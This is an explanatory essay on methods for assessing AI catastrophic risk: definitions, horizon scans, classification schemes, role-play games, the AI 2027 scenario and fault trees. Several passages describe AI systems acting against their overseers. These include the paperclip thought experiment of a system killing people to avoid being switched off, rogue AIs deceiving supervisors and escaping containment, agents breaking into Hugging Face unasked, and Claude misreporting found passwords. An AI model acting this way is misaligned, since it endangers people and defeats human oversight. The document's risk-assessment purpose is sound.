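The arithmetic behind the definition can also exclude other dangers from the list. In one argument, Bostrom assumes a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will one day exist, which gives an expected 10⁵² people. Lowering the probability of losing them by 10⁻²⁰ would then be worth 10³² lives, far more than the number of people now alive. Anyone who accepts this calculation will concentrate on hazards that could end humanity's long-term future. A disaster that killed a billion people but allowed a full recovery would look minor by comparison.

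The philosopher Toby Ord tried to avoid the problem in *The Precipice* (2020) by referring only to humanity's "long-term potential" without defining it. He proposes that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" about what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp answer that people can't tell whether their potential is safe until they have decided what would count as losing it. They add that neither Ord nor Bostrom specifies how large the loss must be or how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same scenario and have no way to settle the disagreement.

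Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study the causes of global catastrophes and of extinction as empirical questions, and deal separately with the moral questions of how bad extinction would be and what kinds of society are worth having. They also want assessments to include "response risk", the harm that a response to a risk could do. Their main example is a proposal Bostrom has explored for preventing technological disasters. Everyone might have to wear a tag with cameras and microphones, and such a system would be very useful to an aspiring dictator.

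Some critics of the paper replied that people with ordinary values should reach much the same priorities. For example, someone might want eight billion unmodified humans to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and give each future person 1% of the weight of a living one. If a life lasts 80 years, about 10 trillion people would live in that time. At 1% each, they count for as much as 100 billion living people, over twelve times the present population. That is reason enough to care a great deal about extinction, even without space colonies or digital minds.

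Others defended the field's unusual values as a division of labour, in which people who care most about the distant future work on it while people with other priorities run almost everything else. That is a reasonable defence of a research field, but a weaker one of policy recommendations such as worldwide surveillance, which would affect people who reject the values behind it. In the comments on Cremer's post about *Democratising Risk* (2021), readers also complained that the paper took on too much and neglected the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. The paper's claim that the field seldom considers stopping a technology is out of date, now that MIRI and FLI campaign to halt superintelligence.

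For AI, the dispute mainly affects outcomes other than mass death. Cremer and Kemp agree that most people would want to avoid extinction, and no sensible assessor will leave out the deaths of billions. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) also describes "ikigai risks", named after a Japanese word for a person's purpose in life. People would be safe and comfortable, but AI would do every meaningful activity better than they could. Whether this is an existential catastrophe, a sad side effect or no great problem depends entirely on one's values. Assessors can avoid much of the confusion by naming the specific outcome, such as a billion deaths or a government that nobody can remove, and stating who judged it bad enough to include.

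### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

Most writing on existential risk treats an AI catastrophe as a single event. Ord includes this in his definition, writing that such a catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive hypothesis and argues that it leaves out the accumulative hypothesis, in which many smaller harms weaken society until an ordinary shock causes an irreversible collapse.

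The usual case for the decisive hypothesis rests on two claims. The orthogonality thesis is that a system could combine any level of intelligence with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that systems with very different goals would benefit from the same intermediate steps, including staying switched on and acquiring resources. In Bostrom's thought experiment, people give a superintelligent system the goal of making paperclips. The system might kill them, without any malice, to stop them switching it off or to use their bodies as raw material. An assessor concerned about this kind of disaster will examine individual systems, asking how capable each one is, what goal it is pursuing and whether people could still stop it.

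An assessor who accepts the accumulative hypothesis looks at society instead. Over ten years, for example, convincing fakes might make people distrust the news and election results, power companies might lay off the engineers who could run the grid by hand, and most banks might come to rely on the same few AI models. None of these changes would be a catastrophe alone, but after them, a cyberattack that the country would once have got through in a week could shut down electricity, payments and government together, and people would not believe official advice about what to do. To detect this growing vulnerability, an assessor would have to track how many hospitals depend on one supplier, how long essential services could run without it, and whether one kind of harm is making another worse.

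The choice of which risks count affects whole categories of harm. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak publicly about the dangers of AI, told CNN in 2023 that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher, were not as "existentially serious" as his own. Kasirzadeh thinks this division is too sharp. Disinformation, mass surveillance and job losses usually appear on lists of social risks, but on the accumulative hypothesis they could also contribute to an existential one.

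However, almost any social harm might weaken society a little, so an assessor using the hypothesis has few grounds for leaving anything out until someone sets the critical thresholds. Kasirzadeh suggests that historical precedents, expert judgement and continual monitoring could help to set them, but leaves the task to others. A reasonable compromise is to list a gradual harm only if the team can name the system it weakens and a measurement that would show the weakening. That keeps the grid engineers on the list and drops vague entries such as "loss of social cohesion".

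### A horizon scan, step by step

Once a team has settled its scope, it needs candidate hazards for its list. It can find them with a horizon scan, a structured search for developments that few people have noticed yet. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017) describes one that CSER ran. The scan used a type of Delphi study, in which experts give their judgements privately, see how the group answered and may then revise their own. William Sutherland, a Cambridge biologist on the team, had used similar scans for years to spot threats to wildlife.

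Scans of this type usually begin with each participant asking colleagues for ideas and writing short descriptions of a few issues. The organisers merge these into a long list, which had 70 entries in CSER's case. Participants then score every entry in private, so that prominent participants cannot sway the others. In the CSER scan, they looked for issues that were emerging, could have a global impact and were not well known outside biological engineering.

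The organisers drop the weaker entries and ask participants to research the rest, preferably choosing people who did not propose an entry and have no stake in its success. Participants then meet to argue about each issue, correct mistakes and merge duplicates. They score the entries privately once more, and the highest-scoring ones make the final list. CSER's scan ended with 20 issues, including automated tools for designing organisms, the manufacture of illegal drugs with engineered microbes, and general-purpose technologies for responding quickly to a pandemic. The last looks like a good choice, since the scan came three years before the first mRNA vaccines for COVID-19.

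The meeting matters because averaging gives little weight to specialist knowledge. Suppose twenty people score an obscure issue out of 100. The one specialist gives it 95, and the other nineteen, who have never heard of it, give it 30. Its average is about 33, well below a duller issue that everyone scores at 50. Explaining the danger in the meeting may raise its score enough in the second round to keep it in, but the issue will not be on the long list if the specialist was never invited.

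CSER repeated the exercise in 2020 with 38 participants from a wider range of countries, and the new list included the malicious use of chemicals that act on the brain. By then, some scans of biology also covered AI. Cremer and Kemp mention one for the World Health Organization that included the use of deep learning to identify new pathogens.

A scan is designed to exclude familiar dangers, such as nuclear war, because they aren't novel. It can therefore add to a list of hazards but should never be the whole list.

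### The 2018 warnings about malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came out of a two-day workshop that researchers held in Oxford in February 2017 on how people might use AI to do harm. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of CSER led the work, and its 26 authors came from 14 institutions, including OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an online civil liberties group. It covers attacks that might happen within about five years and sorts them into three domains. Digital attacks target computer systems, physical attacks use drones and other machines to hurt people or damage property, and political attacks use surveillance, persuasion or deception.

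Brundage and colleagues reasoned mainly from costs. An attack that needs skilled labour is expensive, so attackers choose between attacking many people crudely and attacking a few people well. If AI does the labour, they can attack many people well. Brundage and colleagues expected this to make existing attacks more common, allow some new ones, and make the typical attack more effective and harder to trace.

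**Automated hacking.** The paper predicted that AI would take over much of the work of breaking into computers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few points. The attackers got into a few of their targets, and Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that did not work. The prediction about labour was right, but it came true a couple of years later than expected. Outsiders cannot easily check the figures, because they come from Anthropic, which made the model and could see the attackers' sessions.

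**Attacks with cheap drones.** Brundage and colleagues feared that terrorists would adapt commercial drones and robots, strike from a great distance, and use automation so that one person could do the damage of many. In one of their scenarios, a cleaning robot joins identical robots at a ministry, recognises the finance minister and explodes. The closest large example from 2025 was Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases on 1 June. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries and destroyed or damaged bombers thousands of kilometres from the border. Ukraine said that software could steer a drone along a set route if it lost its signal. But the attacker was a state at war, and President Zelensky said that roughly as many pilots as drones had taken part. Brundage and colleagues were right about the distance and low cost but, at least in this case, wrong about who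 would attack and how few people it would take.

The paper also warned of false news reports with realistic video and sound. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake bulletin in the style of the national broadcaster RTÉ appeared to show the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. This was exactly the technique the paper had described. Connolly won with 63% of the vote, so the fake plainly did not decide the election, but the same video might matter a good deal in a close race.

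These comparisons favour the report because they use warnings that are easy to match to later events. A proper check would score every warning in the report, including those that came to nothing. Even so, the list has held up well for one that experts compiled before ChatGPT existed.

Its larger gap came from its scope. Brundage and colleagues covered only harm that people intend, and deliberately set aside dangers such as companies cutting corners on safety to stay ahead. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, no malicious person was directing them. The report had described this kind of attack well enough, but only as something malicious people would do.

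### Sorting hazards by what breaks

The simplest list has one entry for each hazard, such as asteroids, pandemics and AI. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2018 paper by CSER researchers Avin, Wintle and colleagues (reprinted in 2024), proposes a more elaborate scheme that describes each catastrophe by the critical system that fails, how the failure spreads around the world, and why people did not prevent or contain it.

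A critical system is anything whose disruption could seriously reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. These systems include the planet's physical and chemical cycles, human cells and organs, ecosystems, and technical systems such as food supply and health care. A failure can spread naturally, as dust does through the atmosphere, or through networks that people have built, such as air travel and the internet. It can also spread by copying itself, as viruses, computer worms and some ideas do. Prevention can fail in individuals, in relations between people, in institutions, and at the international level.

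In an asteroid impact, for example, dust spreads through the air and blocks sunlight, so crops cannot grow and the food system fails. The failure of prevention might be that nobody had the technology to deflect the asteroid. A giant volcanic eruption and a nuclear war have very different causes, but both could destroy harvests in the same way. The main advantage of the scheme is that it makes these shared effects easier to see. A country that can produce food without sunlight has some protection against all three disasters, and someone who studied them separately might miss how valuable that is.

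The third part of the description separates cases that look identical in the other two. One pandemic might start because governments spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, and another because of a laboratory accident. The virus could spread in the same way and attack the same organs in both cases, but the first calls for vets and the second for better laboratory rules. Avin and colleagues classified eight scenarios by critical system and means of spread, including "weaponised artificial intelligence". They did not complete a table with all three parts because each scenario would split into too many narrower ones.

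They also hoped that unusual combinations of system and spread would lead researchers to hazards nobody had considered. This is a sensible way to prompt ideas, though most combinations will be impossible or dull, and somebody still has to judge them. The scheme is also limited for AI because it was designed to show where damage occurs, and it shows much less about why an AI system or its developer behaved dangerously.

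### Sorting AI hazards by cause

Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside of CAIS took the opposite approach in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). They sorted hazards by cause and found four main sources.

**Malicious use** covers people who set out to do harm, for example by making a biological weapon or releasing an AI agent with destructive goals. Hendrycks and colleagues also include deliberate concentration of power, such as a government using AI for permanent repression.

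**An AI race** is competition that pushes companies or countries to deploy systems before they are safe and to hand more and more decisions to them. For example, a general might let AI direct a battle only because the enemy's decisions are getting faster. Such steps can each be reasonable for the person taking them and still lead to a terrible overall result.

**Organisational risks** are accidents and failures of care in the laboratories. In 2019, a coding mistake at OpenAI reversed the goal of a language model in training. While the researchers slept, the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text it was supposed to avoid. This was harmless in a weak model. Hendrycks and colleagues cite disasters such as Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to argue that skilled organisations with strong motives to be careful still have serious accidents.

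**Rogue AIs** are systems that people can no longer control. A system might exploit a flaw in the goal it was given, drift towards new goals, seek power because power helps with almost any goal, or deceive the people who supervise it.

The Overview gives an illustrative story for each source and suggests countermeasures, such as legal liability for developers, stronger information security and international coordination. It sorts risks by cause, so readers can usually tell who would have to act. It is less helpful on consequences, and a hospital manager, for example, could not learn from it which services would fail or for how long.

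Grey and Segerie, of the French Center for AI Safety, also sort risks by cause, but they use roughly the usual three kinds, with "misalignment" in place of loss of control. They treat competition, accidents and corporate indifference as "amplifiers" that make all the other risks worse, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues at CAIS treat competition and accidents as sources of risk in their own right. Grey and Segerie's version seems closer to how competition works, since a race does harm only by making some other failure more likely. But the CAIS version gives competition its own place on the list, which is useful because busy readers tend to skip amplifiers.

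### The MIT AI Risk Repository

By 2024 so many organisations had published lists of AI risks that a team led by Peter Slattery at MIT FutureTech compiled them into a public database, the MIT AI Risk Repository. The team searched the literature for existing frameworks and copied in every risk they found, noting its source. The first edition held 777 entries from 43 frameworks, and the database has since grown to more than 1,600 entries.

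The team labelled each entry by cause and by subject. The cause labels show whether a human or an AI system is responsible, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it arises before or after deployment. Each of these three questions also has an "other" option, so there are 27 possible combinations. The seven subject areas include privacy and security, misinformation, malicious actors, and failures of AI systems themselves. The first edition divided these areas into 23 narrower topics.

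The most useful finding was that the average framework covered only about a third of the 23 topics. The most comprehensive covered 70%. Competitive pressure, which the CAIS Overview treats as one of four main sources of catastrophe, appeared in roughly one framework in eight. Someone relying on a single published list, even a good one, would probably have missed most of what the others found.

Unlike the CAIS Overview and the CSER classification, the repository deliberately offers no theory of what matters. It is better for checking a finished list than for starting one. Its total of 1,600 counts mentions, and many entries describe the same danger in different words. A frequently mentioned hazard is also not necessarily an important one. Ranking was done separately in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts. Since the team collects only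 what other people have written, the repository will miss any hazard that everyone has overlooked.

### One hazard in six schemes

The table below illustrates the differences with a single hazard, an AI agent that can break into well-protected computer systems without human help.

| Scheme | Where the agent fits | What the scheme reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive and accumulative risk | Either one devastating attack or years of smaller ones that wear down essential services | Repeated minor break-ins may matter as much as a large one | Who should act |
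| Horizon scan | High on the list while few people know about it, then nowhere | Early warning, at a time when precautions are cheap | The hazard itself, once it is familiar |
| Malicious Use report | The digital domain | Criminals and states can attack more victims at lower cost | Agents that attack when nobody asked them to |
| CSER classification | Technical systems such as power and health care; spread through digital networks; failure to fix flaws or keep backups | Manual backups would help whoever or whatever launched the attack | Why the agent attacked |
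| CAIS Overview | All four sources: a criminal uses it, a rushed company releases it, a careless one lets it escape, or it acts against its developers' wishes | Each cause needs a different remedy | Which services would fail and how far the damage would spread |
| MIT repository | Several entries, mainly under malicious actors, security, and failures of AI systems | Which versions of the danger other people have described | How serious any of them is |

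The CAIS Overview and the CSER classification are probably the most informative pair. The Overview leads an assessor to ask AI companies about access, security and testing, while the CSER classification leads them to look at power companies and hospitals. An assessment that used only the Overview might recommend better safeguards on models and overlook backup generators. The Hugging Face break-in belongs under both rogue AIs, because the agents did something nobody had asked for, and organisational risks, because OpenAI had failed to contain them.

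### Where lists go wrong

That break-in is an example of overlap, the most common fault. Grey and Segerie admit that their categories can't be cleanly separated and expect most real cases to involve a combination. Overlap arises partly because "risk" has several meanings. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four: an unwanted event, its cause, its probability, and its expected harm. A list may therefore include "insufficient testing" (a cause) and "a model helps a terrorist" (an event) as separate dangers, although the first could lead to the second. Anyone who adds up the probabilities will then count the same disaster twice.

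Overlapping entries do little harm in a list meant only to prompt ideas. If anyone is going to estimate or compare the entries, it's better to list one kind of thing, such as events, and record everything else as attributes. In a list of events, the Hugging Face break-in would be a single entry with two causes. Chin takes roughly this approach, describing each catastrophic risk along several dimensions and tracing how it might unfold.

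A list of hazards also reflects the backgrounds of the people who compile it. *What could go wrong?*, part of a continuing literature review on the collapse of societies, collects lists of catastrophes and shows that groups of experts with different backgrounds focus on quite different events. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) measured the make-up of the field in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In a large database, they found 3,437 documents that used the terms "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and grouped them by shared references. Authors in the United States and Britain had contributed around 60% of the publications. About 75% of the authors were men, judging by first names, and so were all ten of the most prolific.

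AI had the most publications, with climate change a close second, but nuclear war did not form a group of its own. Scholars have studied nuclear war since the 1940s, mostly without using either search term. The lack of a separate group suggests that people who call their subject existential risk seldom draw on this older literature, so a team recruited from among them might know too little about nuclear strategy. Recent events also influence which risks get studied. In 2020 the number of documents on pandemics rose, while the number in every other group stayed the same or fell.

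After a workshop that CSER and FHI held in May 2023, 18 researchers called for a wider mix of people and methods in *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023). They argued that the evidence is too thin to justify relying on one approach, and that a few funders should not decide which approaches get support. They accepted that more variety would bring more conflict and slower agreement on priorities. One sceptical reader asked them to specify what deserved another look and what did not. The statement does name neglected disciplines, among them anthropology, archaeology and peace studies, but its case would be stronger if it also named a few hazards that the field has missed by neglecting them.

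A team can get a rough idea of how much it has missed by borrowing a method that biologists use to count fish. Two groups list hazards separately and then compare. If the first finds n₁ hazards, the second finds n₂ and they have m in common, the estimated total is:

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two groups list hazards separately. The first lists 40 and the second lists 30, of which 20 are also on the first list. The second group found half of the first group's hazards, so it probably found about half of all the hazards, which suggests a total of 60. Together the groups found 50, so around ten are missing. The method assumes that the groups work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find, and neither is likely to be true here. Two groups who have read the same books will think of the same hazards, so their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. It is best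 to treat the estimate as a minimum, and to choose a second group as unlike the first as possible.

Finally, some hazards get no attention even when they appear on a good list, because nobody is responsible for them. A company can test its own model, but no company tests what happens when its agents deal with thousands of its competitors' agents. A hospital can check its own supplier without knowing that every other hospital in the region uses the same one. Competition between developers is perhaps the clearest case, since any company can truthfully say that stopping alone would change little.

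Having an official owner is not always enough. Avin and colleagues cite the Fukushima nuclear accident. Before it, the authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also supposed to promote it. A government department meant to attract AI companies would have a similar conflict of interest if it also had to judge their safety.

The team can fix this with little effort by writing beside each hazard who could reduce it, who would notice if it got worse, and whether they have agreed to do so. If there is no one to name, the people who commissioned the assessment need to know that at least as much as they need the rest of the list.

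## Working out how a catastrophe could happen

A hazard list might include AI agents that can break into power grids. For a break-in to cause a catastrophe, the attack would have to spread faster than engineers could restore the power, backup supplies would have to run out, and governments would have to respond too late or make things worse. Assessors write out these steps to estimate how likely each one is and to see where somebody could interrupt the sequence.

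Engineers can use physics to work out most of the steps that would lead to a dam failure. An AI catastrophe would also depend on how companies, governments and perhaps AI systems reacted to one another, so researchers have tried role-playing the events and writing them as stories, as well as drawing diagrams like those engineers use.

### Intelligence Rising

In 2017 Shahar Avin of CSER visited FHI in Oxford and joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI. It "did not end well", according to CSER's web page on *Intelligence Rising*, the exercise he went on to develop. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State worked on the design of the exercise, and a charity called Technology Strategy Roleplay has overseen it since 2022.

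A session usually has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours. The players may be policy staff from governments or companies, or students of AI governance. They play political leaders and their AI advisers, or technology executives and their teams. Each round represents two years, and a game often covers ten to fourteen years.

In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox described the early versions of the game, which they had tested at more than 30 events. In each round the players negotiate, then choose some actions in secret and others in public. They might fund a research project, poach a rival's staff, regulate a product, spy or commit sabotage. A facilitator decides what happens, sometimes using random numbers, and announces the new state of the world. One game ended in 2035 with unemployment at 17.1%, most people content on a basic income,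 and China preparing to build a small city on Mars. Human-level AI had also been developed, and sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

The results of these early games depended heavily on the facilitator's ideas about how the world works, so Avin and his co-designers wrote a more structured version for eight players. They play the president and defence chief of the United States and of China, and the chief executive and head of AI research at Alphabet and at Tencent. Each organisation has a limited supply of "talent" and rolls one die for every unit it puts into a project. Advanced technologies become available only after simpler ones, and a "world chaos" score tracks instability. At the end, the facilitator reveals the secret actions and the players can dispute how the game resolved them.

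The designers ask players to be realistic but not timid. Roughly one action in ten should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. This is a good rule because real decades contain surprises. If each of thirty decisions has a one in ten chance of being unusual, the chance that none of them is unusual is about 4%.

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on 43 games played over four years. An independent party questioned the three lead facilitators about what they had seen. The facilitators reported that races to build more powerful AI were destabilising, and that players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them last. They also reported that cybersecurity mattered a great deal, and that an unexpected crisis could change the course of a whole game.

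These lessons sound plausible, but the people who report them also helped to write the rules. The designers made talent scarce partly to create tension between the players, so the races are unsurprising. The broken agreements are more informative because a player who sees one fail can usually explain why, and the reason may be a step to include in a risk model.

Another purpose of the exercise, according to CSER's page, is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible. That is a reasonable aim for a training course, but if players leave more worried than they arrived, this is evidence that the training works and very little evidence about the size of the risk.

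### Can role-play predict anything?

Avin and colleagues argue that role-play suits problems in which several parties make interacting decisions, nobody knows all the options, and large changes are likely. They cite research by Kesten Green, Scott Armstrong and others on forecasting the decisions people make in conflicts. In one study of nine real conflicts, novices who tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position picked the actual decision 33% of the time and experts 31%, compared with 28% for guessing. When groups of novices played the parts and argued with one another, their decisions matched the real ones 60% of the time.

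That is a large improvement, but at 60% many answers were still wrong. The researchers could also check the answers because the conflicts were over, which nobody can yet do for a game about the 2030s. Avin and colleagues found another weakness in their own sessions. Most players had some idea of what an American president can do, but many knew little about what the head of an AI laboratory does.

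If four separate groups play the same scenario and make the same mistake, the cause is probably the situation, whereas a mistake in a single run could be due to one persuasive player. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario at RAND, an American research organisation. Players formed a mock committee of the US National Security Council and faced a massive cyberattack that the government was struggling to attribute to anyone.

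The choice of players matters too. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which groups of fifteen to twenty senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. Their choices are better evidence of how a government might respond than doctoral students' choices would be, but the officials still made them in a calm room, with a facilitator and no real victims.

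### AI 2027

A written scenario can cover more ground than a four-hour game. The best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that concentrates on building AI systems to do AI research. By early 2026 these systems let OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster. In January 2027 a newer system triples the pace, and by the end of that year AI is better than people at every task. Meanwhile, Chinese intelligence plans to steal the latest model.

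The story then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain continues despite signs that its system is deceiving it, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a design that people can monitor more easily, and humanity survives.

The group wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded it and did the same again. It used the results of about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The group says it was not aiming for any particular ending, but Inference Magazine's review called *AI 2027* "a backwards rationalisation" for how runaway AI progress could happen. Readers cannot tell from the text which is right. But anyone writing a story a second time knows where the first version went, so working forwards protects less against wishful or fearful thinking than it seems to.

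This level of detail is useful because it shows steps that a summary would skip. A claim like "China steals the model" is hard to assess on its own. In the scenario, the thieves have to copy a file of several terabytes from a well-guarded server, they can probably do it only once, and OpenBrain will tighten its security afterwards. A security engineer can judge whether that is realistic and what would stop it.

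The vividness of a story is not evidence that its events are likely. Suppose a scenario has twenty steps, each with a 90% chance of happening if the earlier ones have. The chance of the whole scenario is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Adding details cannot raise that figure, yet readers tend to find detailed stories more believable. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Some estimated the probability of a break together with a Soviet invasion of Poland, and others the probability of a break from any cause. The first group gave a probability about three times as high, even though a break from any cause must be at least as likely because it includes the invasion scenario.

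The AI Futures Project describes the scenario in "AI 2027" as one of many possible futures. In November 2025 it added a note saying that 2027 had been its most likely single year for human-level AI at the time of publication, and that its median estimates were somewhat later, a distinction that is easy to miss because the title gives only one year.

Early successes add some credibility. In a rougher scenario published in 2021, Kokotajlo correctly predicted training runs costing $100 million and American controls on chip exports. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), credits *AI 2027* with predicting the quick takeover of coding agents in early 2026, though he is not a neutral judge, because he rewrote the text of *AI 2027* to make it more readable. The group considers its forecasts up to 2026 much better grounded than the later ones, because they mostly extend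 existing trends. A correct forecast about coding agents shows that the group understands the technology, but it is much weaker evidence on whether an advanced system would deceive its developers, or what a president would do about it. The scenario's two endings depend on those steps.

Readers are less likely to mistake a scenario for a forecast if they are given several incompatible ones. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, started from a list of 25 parameters and ended with five scenarios, which it arranges by the speed of AI progress and by how few organisations control the most advanced systems. In one of them, "The Plateau", models improve but keep failing at basic reasoning. Readers may remember each of these scenarios less well than the story of OpenBrain, the fictional company in "AI 2027".

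### AI 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". Unlike the first, it is a recommendation. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Semafor reported early criticism from people who want AI to advance faster and who reject the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

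Each step of a plan has to be something the people involved could and might do, but the plan, unlike a forecast, doesn't have to describe the most likely future. In a comment on the group's announcement, one reader pointed out that the plan seems to require political leaders to accept the AI safety community's view of the problem by 2028. The reader also asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are and how much legal power it has. The question is fair, because a takeover would remove some of the parties the plan depends on and might make a deal with China easier or harder.

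The most useful part of such a plan for a risk assessor is the list of things that must go right. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely because governments will step in can compare that belief with a detailed account of what governments would have to do.

### Fault trees

A fault tree puts the disaster at the top and works backwards to its possible causes underneath. The causes join at AND gates, where every condition below must hold, or at OR gates, where any one is enough. An event tree works forwards from an initial failure through each safeguard that might or might not work. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 made the first large-scale use of both methods, to estimate the chance of catastrophic accidents at nuclear power stations.

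Tony Barrett and Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute drew a fault tree for AI in a 2017 paper on pathways to superintelligence catastrophe. They focused on a system that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. Broadly, a catastrophe in their tree requires that the system becomes powerful enough to override people, that its actions are unsafe, and that attempts to contain it fail. Other branches cover the system's properties and the conduct of researchers and managers. Barrett and Baum also used influence diagrams, which show how a decision, such as spending more on safety research, would change the chance of a condition lower in the tree.

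They offered the model as a foundation for later estimates. They took its structure from existing writing on superintelligence, so the tree would also omit any pathway that those writers had overlooked. Koessler and Schuett are sceptical of simple trees but think that variations on them could be very useful.

A small invented example shows how the arithmetic works and where it goes wrong. Suppose a catastrophe needs three conditions:

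- A company builds a system that could overpower human control (probability 0.5).
- The system has goals that its developers did not intend (0.2).
- The developers fail to contain it (0.3).

If the conditions are independent, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%. But a system with unintended goals might hide them and try to escape, which would make containment much harder. If the second condition raises the probability of the third to 0.8, the chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08, or 8%.

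The expert who gave 0.3 for a failure of containment may have been right. If containment fails 80% of the time with a badly behaved system and 17.5% of the time with a well-behaved one, the average over both is 30%:

0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.3

The mistake was to use an average instead of the figure for the bad case. An assessor should therefore ask experts how likely containment is to fail *given* that the system has unintended goals, and record the question along with the answer.

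Links between conditions can also lower the total. If developers usually notice unintended goals and lock the system down, so that containment fails only 10% of the time, the total falls to 1%. With the same tree and the same first two numbers, the result ranges from 1% to 8% depending on how the system and its developers react to each other. That interaction deserves more attention than small improvements in the precision of the other inputs.

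Leaving out a branch causes a different error, because it makes the total risk look too low. Suppose one route to a disaster has a probability of 8% and a second, independent route has a probability of 5%. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − (0.92 × 0.95), or about 12.6%. An assessor who left out the second route would report 8%, however carefully they had analysed the first.

### Pathways for different kinds of catastrophe

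Barrett and Baum modelled one kind of disaster, while Chin traced pathways for six: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; sudden loss of control; gradual loss of control; environmental damage; and geopolitical conflict. For each, Chin drew a flowchart of the steps from hazard to harm and compared it with a similar case from history.

Chin also describes every risk along seven dimensions: whether the harm is intended, whether it comes from an AI system's competence or its failure, whether people or AI systems cause it, whether one agent or several are involved, whether causes lead to effects in a straight line or through feedback, whether the harm spreads to outsiders, and whether it is a direct or a knock-on effect. These distinctions help in choosing a method of analysis. Traditional methods such as fault trees work reasonably well for straight-line risks,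 while risks involving feedback require methods that examine how a whole system keeps itself under control.

The labels need checking. Chin classes the weapons pathway as "internalized", meaning the harm falls mainly on those directly involved in the activity. This seems a poor fit for a biological weapon, whose victims would mostly be strangers to both the attacker and the AI company. Anyone using the label to choose countermeasures might neglect those meant to protect the public.

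*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) starts from three possible outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose any real influence over the long-term future and any way of regaining it. Some routes to these outcomes involve a catastrophe in which an AI system causes serious damage, the damage spreads, attempts to stop it fail, and people then fail to survive or recover. Permanent disempowerment could also happen without a disaster. People could hand over one important decision after another and lose the ability to take them back, while remaining healthy and prosperous throughout.

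Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis still ends with a shock, but disempowerment may happen without one. Food stores and emergency power would help people survive a collapse but would do nothing against disempowerment. Safeguards against it include keeping staff who can still do the work, signing contracts that let a government change supplier, and passing laws that let voters reverse a delegation of power.

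Sienicki and Sienicki also insist that each move from one step of a pathway to the next needs its own argument. The argument for extinction has to be especially long, because people live all over the world in very different conditions, and an assessor has to explain why none of them would survive and adapt. The 8% in the example above was the chance that a powerful system with unintended goals escapes containment, so presenting it as the chance of extinction would skip every later step. The paper gives no probability of its own, which is consistent with its method.

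Evidence for the individual steps is thin. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) breaks loss of control into components and finds only "weak plausibility" for most of them. It recommends that policymakers treat this finding as a baseline for monitoring, not as an upper limit on the risk. That seems right, since evidence for a step may be missing because nobody has looked for it. Only a serious search that found nothing would be a reason to lower the step's probability.

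### The 2026 workshop on risk modelling

Two groups have started to build quantitative models of AI misuse, for which there are at least some past attacks to learn from. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches and reports on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Members of both groups helped write the paper, so the comparison is well informed but not independent.

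SaferAI's method multiplies the number of attempts in a specific scenario by their chance of success and the harm from each success. It estimates the risk without AI first, then how much AI adds. As an invented example, suppose 100 criminals each attempt an attack twice a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI doubles the number of criminals, raises the attempts to three each and increases the success rate to 10%, the expected damage rises sixfold to $60 million, even though no single factor more than doubles.

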